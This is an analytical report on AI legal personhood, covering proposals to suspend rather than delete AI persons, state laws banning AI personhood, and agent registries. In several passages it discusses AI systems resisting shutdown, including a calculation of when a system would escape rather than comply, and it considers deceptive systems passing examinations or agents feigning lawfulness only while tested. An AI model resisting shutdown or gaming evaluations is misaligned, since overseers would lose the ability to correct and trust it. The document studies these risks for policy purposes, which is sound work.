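This reply weakens the rest of their argument. AI systems have less reason to rely on rights that humans would readily cancel after a scare, and Salib and Goldstein reject giving AI systems only a right against shutdown partly because humans could take it back. A disaster also may not unite people. Parliament, for example, rescued the East India Company within a few years of the famine in Bengal.

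It is also unclear which systems would qualify, and when. An AI system gains abilities gradually during training. Filan pointed out that the developer might have to stop training once the system became capable enough to have rights, since it might object to further change. Salib had not thought much about this, but said a limit on AI capabilities might be good.

It is also unsettled what would count as one AI system. The rights could belong to each copy of a model, to all its copies together, or to each conversation. Salib would choose a unit that is practical to track and that groups copies with similar goals. The choice would affect who pays for harm. If every copy were a separate legal person, victims would face the same problem as when an owner splits a business among many companies.

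## Whether rights would prevent switching an AI off

Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an owner could no longer switch off an AI system at will. Several well-known critics consider this the main reason to refuse AI systems any rights.

### How the critics state the danger

The Hans India's *AI Rights Debate* quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying that giving advanced models legal rights "would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". He said these models already show signs of self-preservation in experiments, and compared granting them rights to offering citizenship to hostile aliens.

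Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, worries more about how the systems would behave. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) criticises the AI company Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as an open question. He expects a system trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedoms, and thinks controlling it "may well be impossible". A system could behave this way without any change in the law. He also thinks a grant of rights would be permanent. In a passage that appears in Mint's *'Will have disastrous impact on humanity'*, he wrote that once people open this door, "it will not be possible to close" it.

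At a Davos panel with Yuval Harari in January 2026, which Alexander and Simon cite, the physicist Max Tegmark said that granting robots rights first and then building superintelligence would be "the dumbest thing we've ever done in human history".

Lidovky.cz's *V Argentině chtějí robotické „ne-lidské“ společnosti* reports Harari's warning that an AI-run company facing shutdown would defend itself by every available means, and might build up wealth in advance and use it to influence the courts and politicians who could order its deletion. President Milei replied that legal status would help the authorities, because they could then fine, disable or dissolve the company, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026).

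A legal argument can address Bengio's claim, which is about what the law would allow. It is much less useful against Suleyman and Harari, who expect AI systems to resist regardless of the law.

### The case in *The Rights Monster*

A fuller version of the objection comes from Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. They first ask whether an AI system could deserve the standing of a natural person, which they think requires a single conscious subject that lasts over time and can feel pleasure and pain. They argue that current neural networks are probably not conscious, and that even if the networks were, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness, particularly as the most advanced systems come to work more like swarms.

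Some writers worry that an AI system could gain rights through a company without being conscious. Companies have acquired many of the rights of persons over several hundred years. Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* that an AI system running a company would inherit all of these rights, including the right to spend money on elections, and could then argue for more. People also sympathise with AI systems more easily than with companies, so Hoel expects some systems to use almost any rights they receive to "ratchet" toward full personhood. He thinks the purpose of rights is freedom from control, so humans would lose control of these systems along the way.

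A company's rights belong to the company, and its manager can use them only while in charge, so "inherit" is too strong. Under Delaware's draft, the owner could end the manager's use of those rights by dissolving the company. Hoel's description better fits Bayern's memberless company, where nobody can overrule the software.

The history of companies gives the ratchet some support, because the East India Company turned a small set of rights into a large one. But it never gained the standing of a natural person, which Alexander and colleagues treat as a separate category. Hoel and Aguirre's prediction could still hold, because it is about politics, and a rich and persuasive AI system could ask a legislature to change the categories.

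Their main remedy is to require that a natural person control every AI system. They would also register AI systems and make their decisions readable in court, so that nobody could use one to avoid liability. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about existing companies, where legal responsibility remains tied to identifiable humans even though the company is a separate person. Requiring human control would rule out machine-only companies. But it would work only if the person had real power over the system and enough time to supervise it, which Argentina's bill does not ensure.

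Hoel and Aguirre also want developers to use "qualiaphobic" networks, which Hoel's *The Moral Mandate for AI Non-consciousness* describes as designs that fit theories of consciousness as badly as possible. If a system is definitely not conscious, nobody wrongs it by switching it off. Suleyman would go further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). He told his followers that if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would call for everyone to stop developing AI until they could design consciousness out.

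Both plans need a way to tell whether a system is conscious. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that any such test needs interpretation and can always be disputed. A qualiaphobic design would therefore weaken an AI system's claim to personhood without settling it.

### Which AI persons raise the problem

In their reply to the critics, Alexander and Simon assume that some future AI systems will become persons. They do not recommend building such systems, and they think none exists today. They describe their proposal as a plan B in case a ban fails.

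They first set companies aside because they think the state can already switch off an AI-run company by dissolving it. To stop the software as well, though, an official would need access to the servers.

Rights could prevent people from switching an AI off only if it were a natural person, whose status the state cannot revoke. Alexander and Simon suggest that to qualify as one, an AI system might have to reason, govern itself, keep one identity over time and perhaps have feelings. It might also need a strong inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises. A system that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so the law would not stop people from installing an off-switch in it.

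The moral requirement excludes dangerous systems only if examiners can recognise them. A deceptive system might pass, and the state could not withdraw the system's personhood after discovering the mistake.

### Suspension and deletion

The reply depends most on the difference between suspending a system and deleting it. An AI system's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its state includes its memory and unfinished work. An operator who saves both can stop the system and later restart it from the same point.

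Alexander and Simon assume that an AI person would have a right to continuity of existence, much like a human's right to life. The right would protect it from deletion and the loss of its identity. They argue that suspension causes neither, because the system still exists in storage. Suspension restricts only its liberty, which governments may restrict if they follow a fair procedure. They compare suspension to dreamless sleep, except that a sleeping human still grows older.

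Alexander and Simon's evidence that storage is affordable is Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. A forum post, *the alignment problem is upstream of the model*, notes that Anthropic gives the tendency of advanced models to avoid shutdown as one reason for the policy. But as Alexander and Simon describe it, the promise covers only weights. An AI person's memories would be in its state, and saving the state of every running system could cost much more.

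Courts that balance one right against another normally expect a government to use the least restrictive measure that will protect the public, so suspending an AI would be far easier to justify than deleting it. Alexander and Simon concede that if deletion were the only way to stop a system that might be dangerous, the law might not allow it.

### Precedents and the due-process test

American law already lets the state confine people without convicting them of a crime. The state can commit people whose mental illness makes them dangerous, quarantine people with infectious diseases and hold defendants before trial. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence for commitment, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Alexander and Simon also cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) on quarantine, which is weaker support because the case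 upheld a fine for refusing a smallpox vaccination, not a quarantine.

The US Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law. Courts decide how much process is due using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a dispute over disability benefits. They weigh what the person stands to lose against the government's interest, and consider how likely the procedure is to produce a mistake and how far added safeguards would reduce that risk. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court let the government stop the payments before holding a full hearing.

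### A suspected cyberattack

Suppose an AI person that maintains a hospital group's computers starts collecting passwords for a regional power grid.

Under Alexander and Simon's plan, a separate monitoring AI without personhood could immediately suspend an AI with personhood whose behaviour matched published signs of danger. They suggest using Scientist AI, which Bengio has proposed as a safer kind of system. It would be highly intelligent but have few goals and few ways to affect the world. It is an awkward choice because a monitor that can switch off other systems needs considerable power to act.

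The plan does not say how much evidence the monitor would need. A court might require probable cause, as for an arrest, and the passwords would probably meet that standard. The *Mathews* test also favours acting first, since the suspect would lose a few days of activity, whereas an attack could leave a whole region without power.

Mistaken suspensions are a bigger problem. If 100 out of a million AI persons were preparing attacks, a monitor that caught 99% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would suspend 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent systems. Only about one suspension in a hundred would be justified. A second check that cleared 99% of the innocent systems would leave only about 100 of them suspended, so a court would have good reason to require such a check.

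A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart the suspect. The suspect would be unconscious, so an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it and could appeal. Alexander and Simon set no deadline for the hearing. A sensible model might be the American rule that a judge must normally confirm probable cause within 48 hours of an arrest without a warrant. To keep the suspect suspended for longer, the government might need clear and convincing evidence, as it does for civil commitment. If the attack had already happened, the suspect would face a criminal trial with a higher burden of proof, and the punishment could include deletion.

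Because the suspension comes first, legal delay would not give the suspect time to attack. This is a good answer to Bengio, as long as courts do not require a hearing first and the suspect's agent cannot get an order blocking the suspension. Delay would still hurt the hospitals. If they could not treat patients without the system, officials might hesitate to suspend it, or might rush the review.

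Alexander and Simon justify suspending a system by the danger it poses to the public, so an owner could not switch one off just because a newer one was cheaper. The same is true under Salib and Goldstein's proposal.

### A million copies

Suppose the suspect has a million copies. If each copy is a separate person, each is entitled to a hearing. If a hearing took one hour, 100 boards each sitting 2,000 hours a year would need five years to hear them all, and innocent copies would stay suspended while they waited. If all the copies are one person, a single hearing is enough, but a copy that did nothing wrong could lose its liberty because of what another copy did.

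A possible compromise is to quarantine the copies. After an outbreak on a ship, health officials can isolate everyone aboard without proving that each passenger is ill. Similarly, the copies share the same weights, so a dangerous tendency in one is evidence about the others. Officials could suspend them all, then examine their separate memories and release those that appeared safe. They would still have to find every copy, including those on servers abroad.

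Alexander and Simon think a lasting identity may be easier to establish for a robot that has its own memory and cannot be backed up. But such a robot would be the hardest to suspend safely, because if its hardware failed in storage, there would be no copy to restart it from.

### Evidence about what a system will do

The board would have to decide what the suspect was planning. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that the science of reading a neural network's inner workings is at an early stage, so the board would depend heavily on experts. Many of them would probably work for AI companies with an interest in the result. AI members of the board might understand the evidence better, but a member built on the same model as the suspect could have the same defect.

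Alexander and Simon expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part of their plan. They cite no-fly lists, the COMPAS software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and a Chicago system that scored people's risk of involvement in violent crime. The fact that officials act on such predictions is poor evidence that the predictions are accurate. The COMPAS and Chicago systems also had records of many earlier human cases to learn from, whereas the first AI persons would have almost no history.

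### Suspension without an end

Alexander and Simon concede that a suspension that never ends is equivalent to deletion. They would require regular reviews and suggest that the government should have to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no known method could make the system safe without harming its autonomy. The law might also require the government to fund research into repairing suspended systems.

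American courts would probably allow an AI with rights to be suspended for a very long time. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas law that let the state keep confining a sex offender after his prison sentence because of the danger he still posed.

Frequent reviews protect the AI system but create a risk for the public. If each yearly review had a 2% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system, the chance of a wrongful release within 50 years would be about 64%. Unlike a human prisoner, who ages and dies, a stored system would be as capable at its fiftieth review as at its first. By then the world might have better defences, though Alexander and Simon accept that some risk would remain.

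### Whether a capable system would comply

Legal permission to suspend a system is useless if the system can prevent the suspension. Alexander and Simon note that safety researchers worry more about this resistance than about the law. They argue that rights would help, because a system that trusts a promise to restart it has less to lose by accepting suspension. Like the argument that trade would keep the peace, this one depends on the system believing that humans will keep their promises.

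A simple calculation shows when the promise works. Let *V* be the value the system places on continuing to pursue its goals. Let *r* be the chance that someone will restart it with those goals intact, and *q* the chance that it can escape if it resists. Ignoring the time it would lose, complying is worth *rV* and resisting is worth *qV*. The system therefore does better to comply when

*r* > *q*.

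If shutdown means deletion, *r* is zero, and even a 5% chance of escape makes resistance worthwhile. If *r* is 80%, resistance is worthwhile only when the chance of escape is above 80%.

But Alexander and Simon would also allow compulsory retraining, which they compare to psychiatric treatment. Retraining a misaligned system is meant to change its goals, so a system that expects it has little chance of restarting with its goals intact, and *r* falls back towards zero. The promise of a restart would reassure a wrongly suspected system that expected the board to clear it, but would do little to persuade one that was really planning an attack.

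Alexander and Simon have a partial answer. They would prefer to educate AI systems in ways that respect their autonomy, and they think systems with human-level intelligence may be able to revise their own values as people do. If so, a system might not regard every change in its goals as a loss. This is a hope about how future systems will think, and a legal guarantee cannot make it true.

### What existing law settles

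Some of Alexander and Simon's reply follows from existing legal doctrine. Governments can dissolve companies and confine dangerous people, sometimes before a full hearing. An AI system with the standing of a natural person would have no obvious claim to more liberty than a human has. Bengio's statement that people would not be allowed to shut such systems down is therefore too broad, at least for temporary suspension in the United States.

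No court has had to decide whether years in storage would be a small loss of liberty for an AI person or something close to death, so we can only predict how judges would rule. Alexander and Simon compare suspension to quarantine and sleep. The system's lawyer could compare it to putting a healthy person into a coma, which quarantine law does not allow. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law develops by analogy and expects this to lead eventually to some form of AI personhood. A judge's choice of analogy could also determine how easily the government could switch the system off.

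A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by including a power to suspend AI persons and a deadline for hearings in any law that recognised them. This would work well for rights the legislature had created. If judges decided that the Constitution protected AI persons, however, the legislature could add to their constitutional rights but not take them away.

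## Laws that refuse AI legal personhood

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU law, to consider several ways to compensate people injured by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", a legal status that would make them responsible for "making good any damage they may cause". As Ehrett points out, Parliament wanted to assign liability, not to give robots rights for their own sake.

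In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They thought the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction, and they denied that existing law left victims without a remedy. They argued against giving a robot the status of a natural person, because it would then acquire human rights, and against treating it like a company, because a company needs humans to represent and direct it. That requirement was part of existing law, and a legislature could change it.

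Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017) that people could use an AI person as a liability shield, leaving victims with a claim against something that owned very little. They also argued that if the AI person broke the law on its own, a court might have no effective way to punish it.

In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man run over by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. The case supports the warning about liability shields, but it also shows that owners can build one with ordinary companies, without AI personhood.

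Bryson broadens her earlier objection in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026), arguing that no artefact can be a human's peer. She worries particularly about artefacts that people can manufacture and copy quickly.

The European proposal did not advance. In October 2020, the European Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, and the EU later extended producers' liability to software instead.

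### Four state laws

Idaho passed the first American law against AI personhood in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The law's sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, was mainly worried about animals and nature. She told a Senate committee that the farming industry had brought the issue to her, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), by a law professor who works on animal rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that could have included humans and companies. Within a week she replaced it with a bill about "nonhuman animals" that preserved the legal status of existing kinds of company.

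Three more states followed:

| State | Date | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Signed 31 March 2022, in force 1 July 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | In force 12 April 2023 | The term "person" does "not include" AI |
| Utah | Signed 20 March 2024, in force 1 May 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI |
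| Tennessee | Public Chapter 781, 28 April 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, an algorithm, software, hardware or "any type of machine" |

Only Idaho and Utah prohibit AI personhood outright. North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) just defines "person", a word that appears throughout the state's statutes. An earlier draft would have denied personhood even to new corporations. Tennessee's bill originally defined "life" and "human being" as well as "person", but the Senate kept only "person", according to LegiList's *SB 837* (2025). A court in North Dakota or Tennessee could still, in theory, recognise some right of an AI system under judge-made law.

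Utah's law is much stricter. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the "rights and obligations" of an individual or any other legal person. A Utah court therefore cannot give an AI system the legal status of a company, even to make it pay for harm.

Legislators have struggled to explain why companies should be persons when AI systems should not. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, finds that legislators treat human genetics as the test for personhood, which no company could pass. In Utah, Senator Michael Kennedy denied that corporations had been granted personhood, although Liebman notes that the state's code counts them as persons.

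### What the laws change

AI systems had no legal personhood in these states before, so the laws did not change their status. The laws mainly limit judges, who can sometimes extend the law case by case where no statute forbids it. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has observed that American law has never had a single definition of a person. That gives judges some freedom to extend personhood, though few seem likely to extend it to AI soon.

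The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings lawsuits on behalf of animals, argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025) that Utah's restriction on the courts was vague and unconstitutional. A trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it was not a dispute the court could properly hear, so no court has yet ruled on whether a legislature may limit judges in this way.

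Utah's law also bars the legislature from recognising AI persons. This restriction is mostly symbolic, because a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. A federal court ruling that the US Constitution protects some AI system would also override all four laws.

### Broader bills

Since 2025, state legislators have written bills mainly about AI, some of which also cover consciousness. Ohio's House Bill 469 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and denies them any form of legal personhood, as quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*. Missouri and Wisconsin have had similar bills. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) reports that these newer bills also bar AI systems from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

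The declarations about consciousness are unnecessary. A company is a legal person without being conscious, so a state can refuse AI personhood whatever it believes about AI minds. The declarations are also premature. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

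Oklahoma's House passed a personhood ban by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In September Adrielle Camuel, a Kentucky Democrat, proposed a ban that would also stop defendants from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). But by that month only the four laws above had been enacted. Wisconsin's bill failed. The Missouri and Oklahoma legislatures end their regular sessions in May, so sponsors there will probably have to start again in 2027. Ohio's bill was still pending in June, and the state's session runs to the end of December.

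*Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post about bills in twelve states, reports that many of the bills have nearly identical wording and that there has been almost no organised opposition. The votes may therefore be lopsided because few people have argued the other side.

### Blame, copies and wealth

Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI systems for accidents. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he reasoned, for example, that if a self-driving car is not a person, its maker cannot blame it for a crash.

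A ban prevents the car from becoming the defendant, but it does not make the company liable. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must still show that somebody was careless, and the company can answer that nobody could have predicted what the software did. California's AB 316, described in AI Humanist's *What is a person?*, addresses part of this problem by forbidding a defendant who used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not address personhood, and it probably helps victims more than the four bans do.

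Brakel argues that "one person, one vote" assumes that nobody can mass-produce persons, but a developer could create millions of near-identical AI systems overnight. Something similar happened on a small scale in Newark, Delaware, which used to let companies that owned property vote in local referendums. One property manager who controlled many of these companies cast 31 votes, and the city then changed its rules. A legislature could likewise deny AI systems the vote without denying them every other right, since most nonhuman legal persons already cannot vote.

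Brakel also fears that AI systems with a right to free speech could flood public debate and challenge modest safeguards in court, such as a rule that they label their output. A personhood ban offers little protection against this. Ehrett recounts that when a teenager's parents sued the chatbot company Character.AI after his suicide, the company argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. If she had accepted the defence, the right would have belonged to the company or its users, and a state ban on AI personhood could not have removed it.

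The bans are more useful for stopping AI agents from accumulating independent wealth. An agent that cannot own anything cannot legally build up a fortune in its own name to spend on lawyers or politicians. To get around this, it would need a company or a cooperative human to hold the money.

### What a ban might rule out

Heather Alexander, who also co-wrote the off-switch proposal, and Lucius Caviola of the University of Cambridge argue in AI Frontiers that the bans could rule out useful ways to hold AI agents accountable. They imagine an advanced agent that harms someone when no person or company is clearly at fault. A court could fine the agent if it had assets, or cut off its access to computing power. The agent wouldn't need to be conscious for these penalties to work, as long as it had goals that required money or computing power.

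Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, would cover many of these cases without AI personhood. The argument for personhood is stronger when an agent keeps running after its owner is gone, though Alexander and Caviola say we need much more study of whether penalties would influence an agent. They do not think today's language models should be legal persons, and they say it is unclear whether legal status would strengthen or weaken human control.

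They would prefer narrower bans, such as bans on AI voting, marriage between humans and AI systems, or AI access to bank accounts or the stock market. A ban on bank accounts is hard to reconcile with their main argument, because an agent without an account would have little money to pay a fine.

Alexander and Caviola also warn that laws can be difficult to undo. Tony Rost makes a similar complaint in The Regulatory Review, noting that none of the bans has an expiry date. He suggests that Oklahoma's could have lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or that a finding by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, could trigger a review. Rost fears that officials will otherwise treat the matter as closed. He compares the bans to Congress's 1996 decision to stop the Centers for Disease Control from using money to promote gun control. Congress did not forbid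 research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96%. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because the AI laws do not restrict research money.

Giving a ban an expiry date would be sensible, but even without one, a premature ban is easier to correct than a premature grant of rights. Repealing a ban takes no property from anyone, while withdrawing rights would disrupt the AI systems' contracts and harm people who relied on them, and the systems might resist. The main reason to doubt this is Salib and Goldstein's view that waiting too long to grant rights could itself provoke a conflict.

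### A company run by an AI agent

Suppose Maria forms her delivery company in Idaho and lets an AI agent make all its decisions. Idaho law denies the agent personhood, but the company is the legal person, as in Bayern's method, so the agent needs no rights of its own. Alexander and Caviola acknowledge that existing laws do not settle whether a non-person can run a corporation.

Linda Halsey, whose 2024 article Liebman cites, argues that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" run by AI. A court could probably avoid the conflict by treating the company as a person and the AI as its tool. A smaller difficulty is that the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) protects business entities that the state recognised before 1 July 2022. This presumably refers to kinds of entity, not individual companies, because otherwise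 every company formed since then would be in doubt. A new kind, such as Delaware's AIC, would not be protected, so one might be open to challenge in Idaho.

The sponsors of Tennessee's law mentioned AI chief executives in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), but the law does not expressly forbid them. It could restrict them indirectly where another statute requires a company's manager to be a "person", as the uniform LLC act does. But the software in Bayern's method is not a manager.

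The broader bills also ban AI from owning property and holding corporate office. The property ban would hardly affect Maria's company, because the company, not the AI, would own everything. The office ban is more relevant, because it would stop a company from formally appointing an AI agent as its manager. But Maria could still appoint a cousin who approved whatever the agent proposed. If Delaware's bill passes, she could also form the company there and rely on the internal affairs doctrine to keep Delaware's rules on managers.

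To close these gaps, a state would have to regulate the business itself. For example, it could refuse a delivery licence to any company, wherever it was formed, that had no human with the power and time to overrule its software. That rule would protect human control better than declaring that software is not a person, though inspectors would have to check that the human really used the power.

### Public opinion

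In June 2026 the news site The Center Square and the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights surveyed registered voters in their Voters' Voice Poll. As Brakel paraphrases the results, 77% thought AI should always be treated as a tool controlled by humans, and 11% thought advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

The result shows broad support for human control but is weaker evidence of support for a complete ban. A voter could want humans to control every AI system and still want victims to be able to sue one. Neither answer covers a company that an AI agent runs for a human owner. Voters may also dislike other parts of a ban that covers more than AI. In a Utah State University survey, 60% of Utahns supported a "rights of nature" approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake, but Utah's law against AI personhood also bars personhood for the lake.

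## Registered AI agents with duties but no rights

AI agents can trade without legal personhood, but a seller that receives an order from one still needs to know who sent it and who will pay. Several scholars therefore propose rules that would identify each agent, link it to a person responsible for it, and require it to obey the law, but would not give it rights.

### A registered agent buys tyres

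Suppose Maria's delivery company uses an AI agent to buy tyres for its vans. *Law at the Speed of AI* details how a registry could handle this. Maria would register the agent before it bought anything, either with a government office or with a government-accredited independent body. The entry would tie the agent to her company and to documents that define what the agent may do. Leibo and colleagues would have the registrar check her identity and the agent's code before issuing a credential.

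When the agent orders tyres, it presents the credential to the dealer. The dealer's software checks that the agent is registered, that the credential is genuine and still valid, and that nobody has recorded a withdrawal. If the agent has passed the job to a second agent, the software also checks that the second agent's permission is no wider than the first's. The tyres cost €600 and Maria has allowed up to €1,000 per order, so the sale goes through. If the bill goes unpaid, the dealer sues Maria's company.

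Maria can withdraw the agent's permission at any time, and the system that manages its credential then notifies sellers. A seller that misses the notice may keep accepting the credential until it expires. If the agent placed a €600 order every ten minutes, a credential valid for a day could expose Maria to another 144 orders, worth €86,400. One valid for an hour would limit this to six orders, worth €3,600. But shorter credentials must be renewed more often, which makes trade more dependent on the renewal system, and a fault in that system would also stop agents that are working properly.

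Maria might also owe money for orders placed after she withdrew permission. Under the common law, people who have presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to a trader who does not know the authority has ended. An English court applied this rule in *Drew v Nunn* (1879), where the principal's insanity had ended the agent's authority. Maria could agree with her regular suppliers that a recorded withdrawal counts as notice, but binding other traders would take legislation.

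The permission also covers only what its drafter anticipated. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's example of an AI agent that runs an online business profitably through dubious practices. A spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not stop it from misleading customers about prices. The design adds a check by a second AI system, which can refer doubtful cases to a human. The design still needs testing in practice. Nooriam, the company that developed and currently maintains the registry's protocols, stands to gain if governments adopt them.

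### Liability for what nobody foresaw

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that legal identity is an invention. In the fourth century BCE, the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its people so it could tax them. In ancient Athens, a man had to register as a citizen before he could own land or enforce a contract in court. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued, but AI agents have no comparable system.

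The simplest rule would make the registered person liable for everything the agent does. Hadfield and Koh explain that this would depart from most existing law, which seldom holds people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. Even strict product liability makes exceptions for some unforeseeable events. Someone who appoints a human agent is normally liable only for acts within the authority the agent had or appeared to have. That limit is hard to apply to an AI agent told only to "go make $1 million". Hadfield and Koh's alternative is to make the agent a legal person with assets that a court could seize.

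Kolt finds that the current rules give owners a perverse incentive to supervise their agents less. An owner's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the owner exercises, so less supervision could reduce that liability.

*Law at the Speed of AI* offers a partial answer. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. In well-publicised incidents, AI agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. So if Maria's agent deleted a supplier's records, she could hardly argue that nobody had predicted that particular deletion. The answer is less useful for new kinds of harm, such as a market crash caused by thousands of agents that each behaved sensibly.

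A legislature could make strict liability a condition of registration. Owners would then have a reason to supervise their agents closely, because they would be liable even for harm they didn't know their agents were causing. The rule would be harsh on small businesses that could not insure against the risk, so it would make sense to apply it first to agents permitted to do dangerous things.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

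Victims can use a registry to find out whom to sue, but registration does not make an agent obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose imposing legal duties on AI agents directly and requiring people to design them to refuse illegal orders. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which serve their owner loyally and break the law whenever doing so is to the owner's advantage. A competent henchman would avoid crimes that were easy to detect, so it would do the most harm where detection was unlikely.

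O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI agent with duties a "legal actor". The law would attribute actions to the agent and could judge them unlawful, without recognising that the agent has any interests that deserve protection. The law already separates rights from duties for young children, who have many rights and few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues also respond to the objection that an AI agent is just a tool, like a knife, which we don't blame for a stabbing. They argue that if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

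Many crimes require intent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an AI agent could have intent without being conscious, because an intention may be little more than a disposition to act towards some end and avoid whatever would prevent it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is more cautious, and suggests that legislatures may have to amend laws that rely on intent. It also warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI agents. An agent could therefore do damage while obeying every existing law. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules that prevent people from manipulating financial markets.

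An AI agent that owns nothing cannot pay a fine, so its duties have to be enforced through people. O'Keefe and colleagues list several options. The law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents obey it. It could forbid anyone to knowingly possess an agent that does not. It could also impose strict liability on anyone who makes such an agent available or knowingly uses one.

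They doubt that penalties after the event would be enough. A capable agent may hide what it did, a company may have too little money to pay, and legal immunities protect governments from many lawsuits. They would therefore require agents to pass a test before deployment in high-stakes work, especially in government. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a reply to the proposal, accepts that duties without personhood make sense but warns that the scheme may reward AI systems for simulating lawfulness. An agent that recognised the test could obey the law only until the test ended. Regulators would need to keep checking agents after deployment, which is easier if a registry records where the agents are.

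Which laws the agents should follow is also unsettled. O'Keefe and colleagues would prioritize the core of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic rules against injuring people, over more obscure rules, and might let an agent take some legal risks. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) was not meant to record a consensus.

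### Splitting the bundle

In arguing for dividing up personhood, Leibo and colleagues borrow from Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities can divide ownership into separate rights. For example, a person may be allowed to use a piece of land but not to sell it.

Leibo and colleagues go further than O'Keefe and colleagues by recommending a basic form of personhood for agents with no identifiable owner. But one of their penalties does not seem to require personhood. If every agent must hold a registration certificate to trade, a court can cancel an agent's certificate whether or not the agent is a person, just as a state can take an unsafe lorry off the road. Other agents would refuse to deal with an agent without a certificate, because they could lose their own for doing so. Leibo and colleagues compare this penalty to medieval outlawry, in which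 a court withdrew the law's protection from an offender.

Leibo and colleagues also describe a registry based on relationships. An agent could register only if another party agreed to supervise it, and that supervisor would face milder penalties if the agent caused harm. Agents in the same organisation might go on probation together. These penalties would give those closest to an agent a reason to watch it, but could also give them a reason to hide what it had done.

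### What payment networks and banks have built

Payment companies are building the identity part of this scheme without waiting for legislation. In September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work on a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). It would link each AI agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* adds that the three would share certification requirements and keep monitoring agents after certifying them. Each network would still decide for itself which agents to accept, so Visa could turn away an agent that Mastercard accepted.

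Banks have started to allow AI agents in controlled trials. Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce* reports that Mastercard, the payment processor Worldline and the Dutch bank ING recently completed a live purchase by an AI agent, with every step handled in Europe. Mastercard is also developing a system called Verifiable Intent, meant to trace each agent's action to a customer's explicit consent. The evidence comes from Mastercard itself and concerns supervised demonstrations, so it reveals little about how the system would cope with determined fraud.

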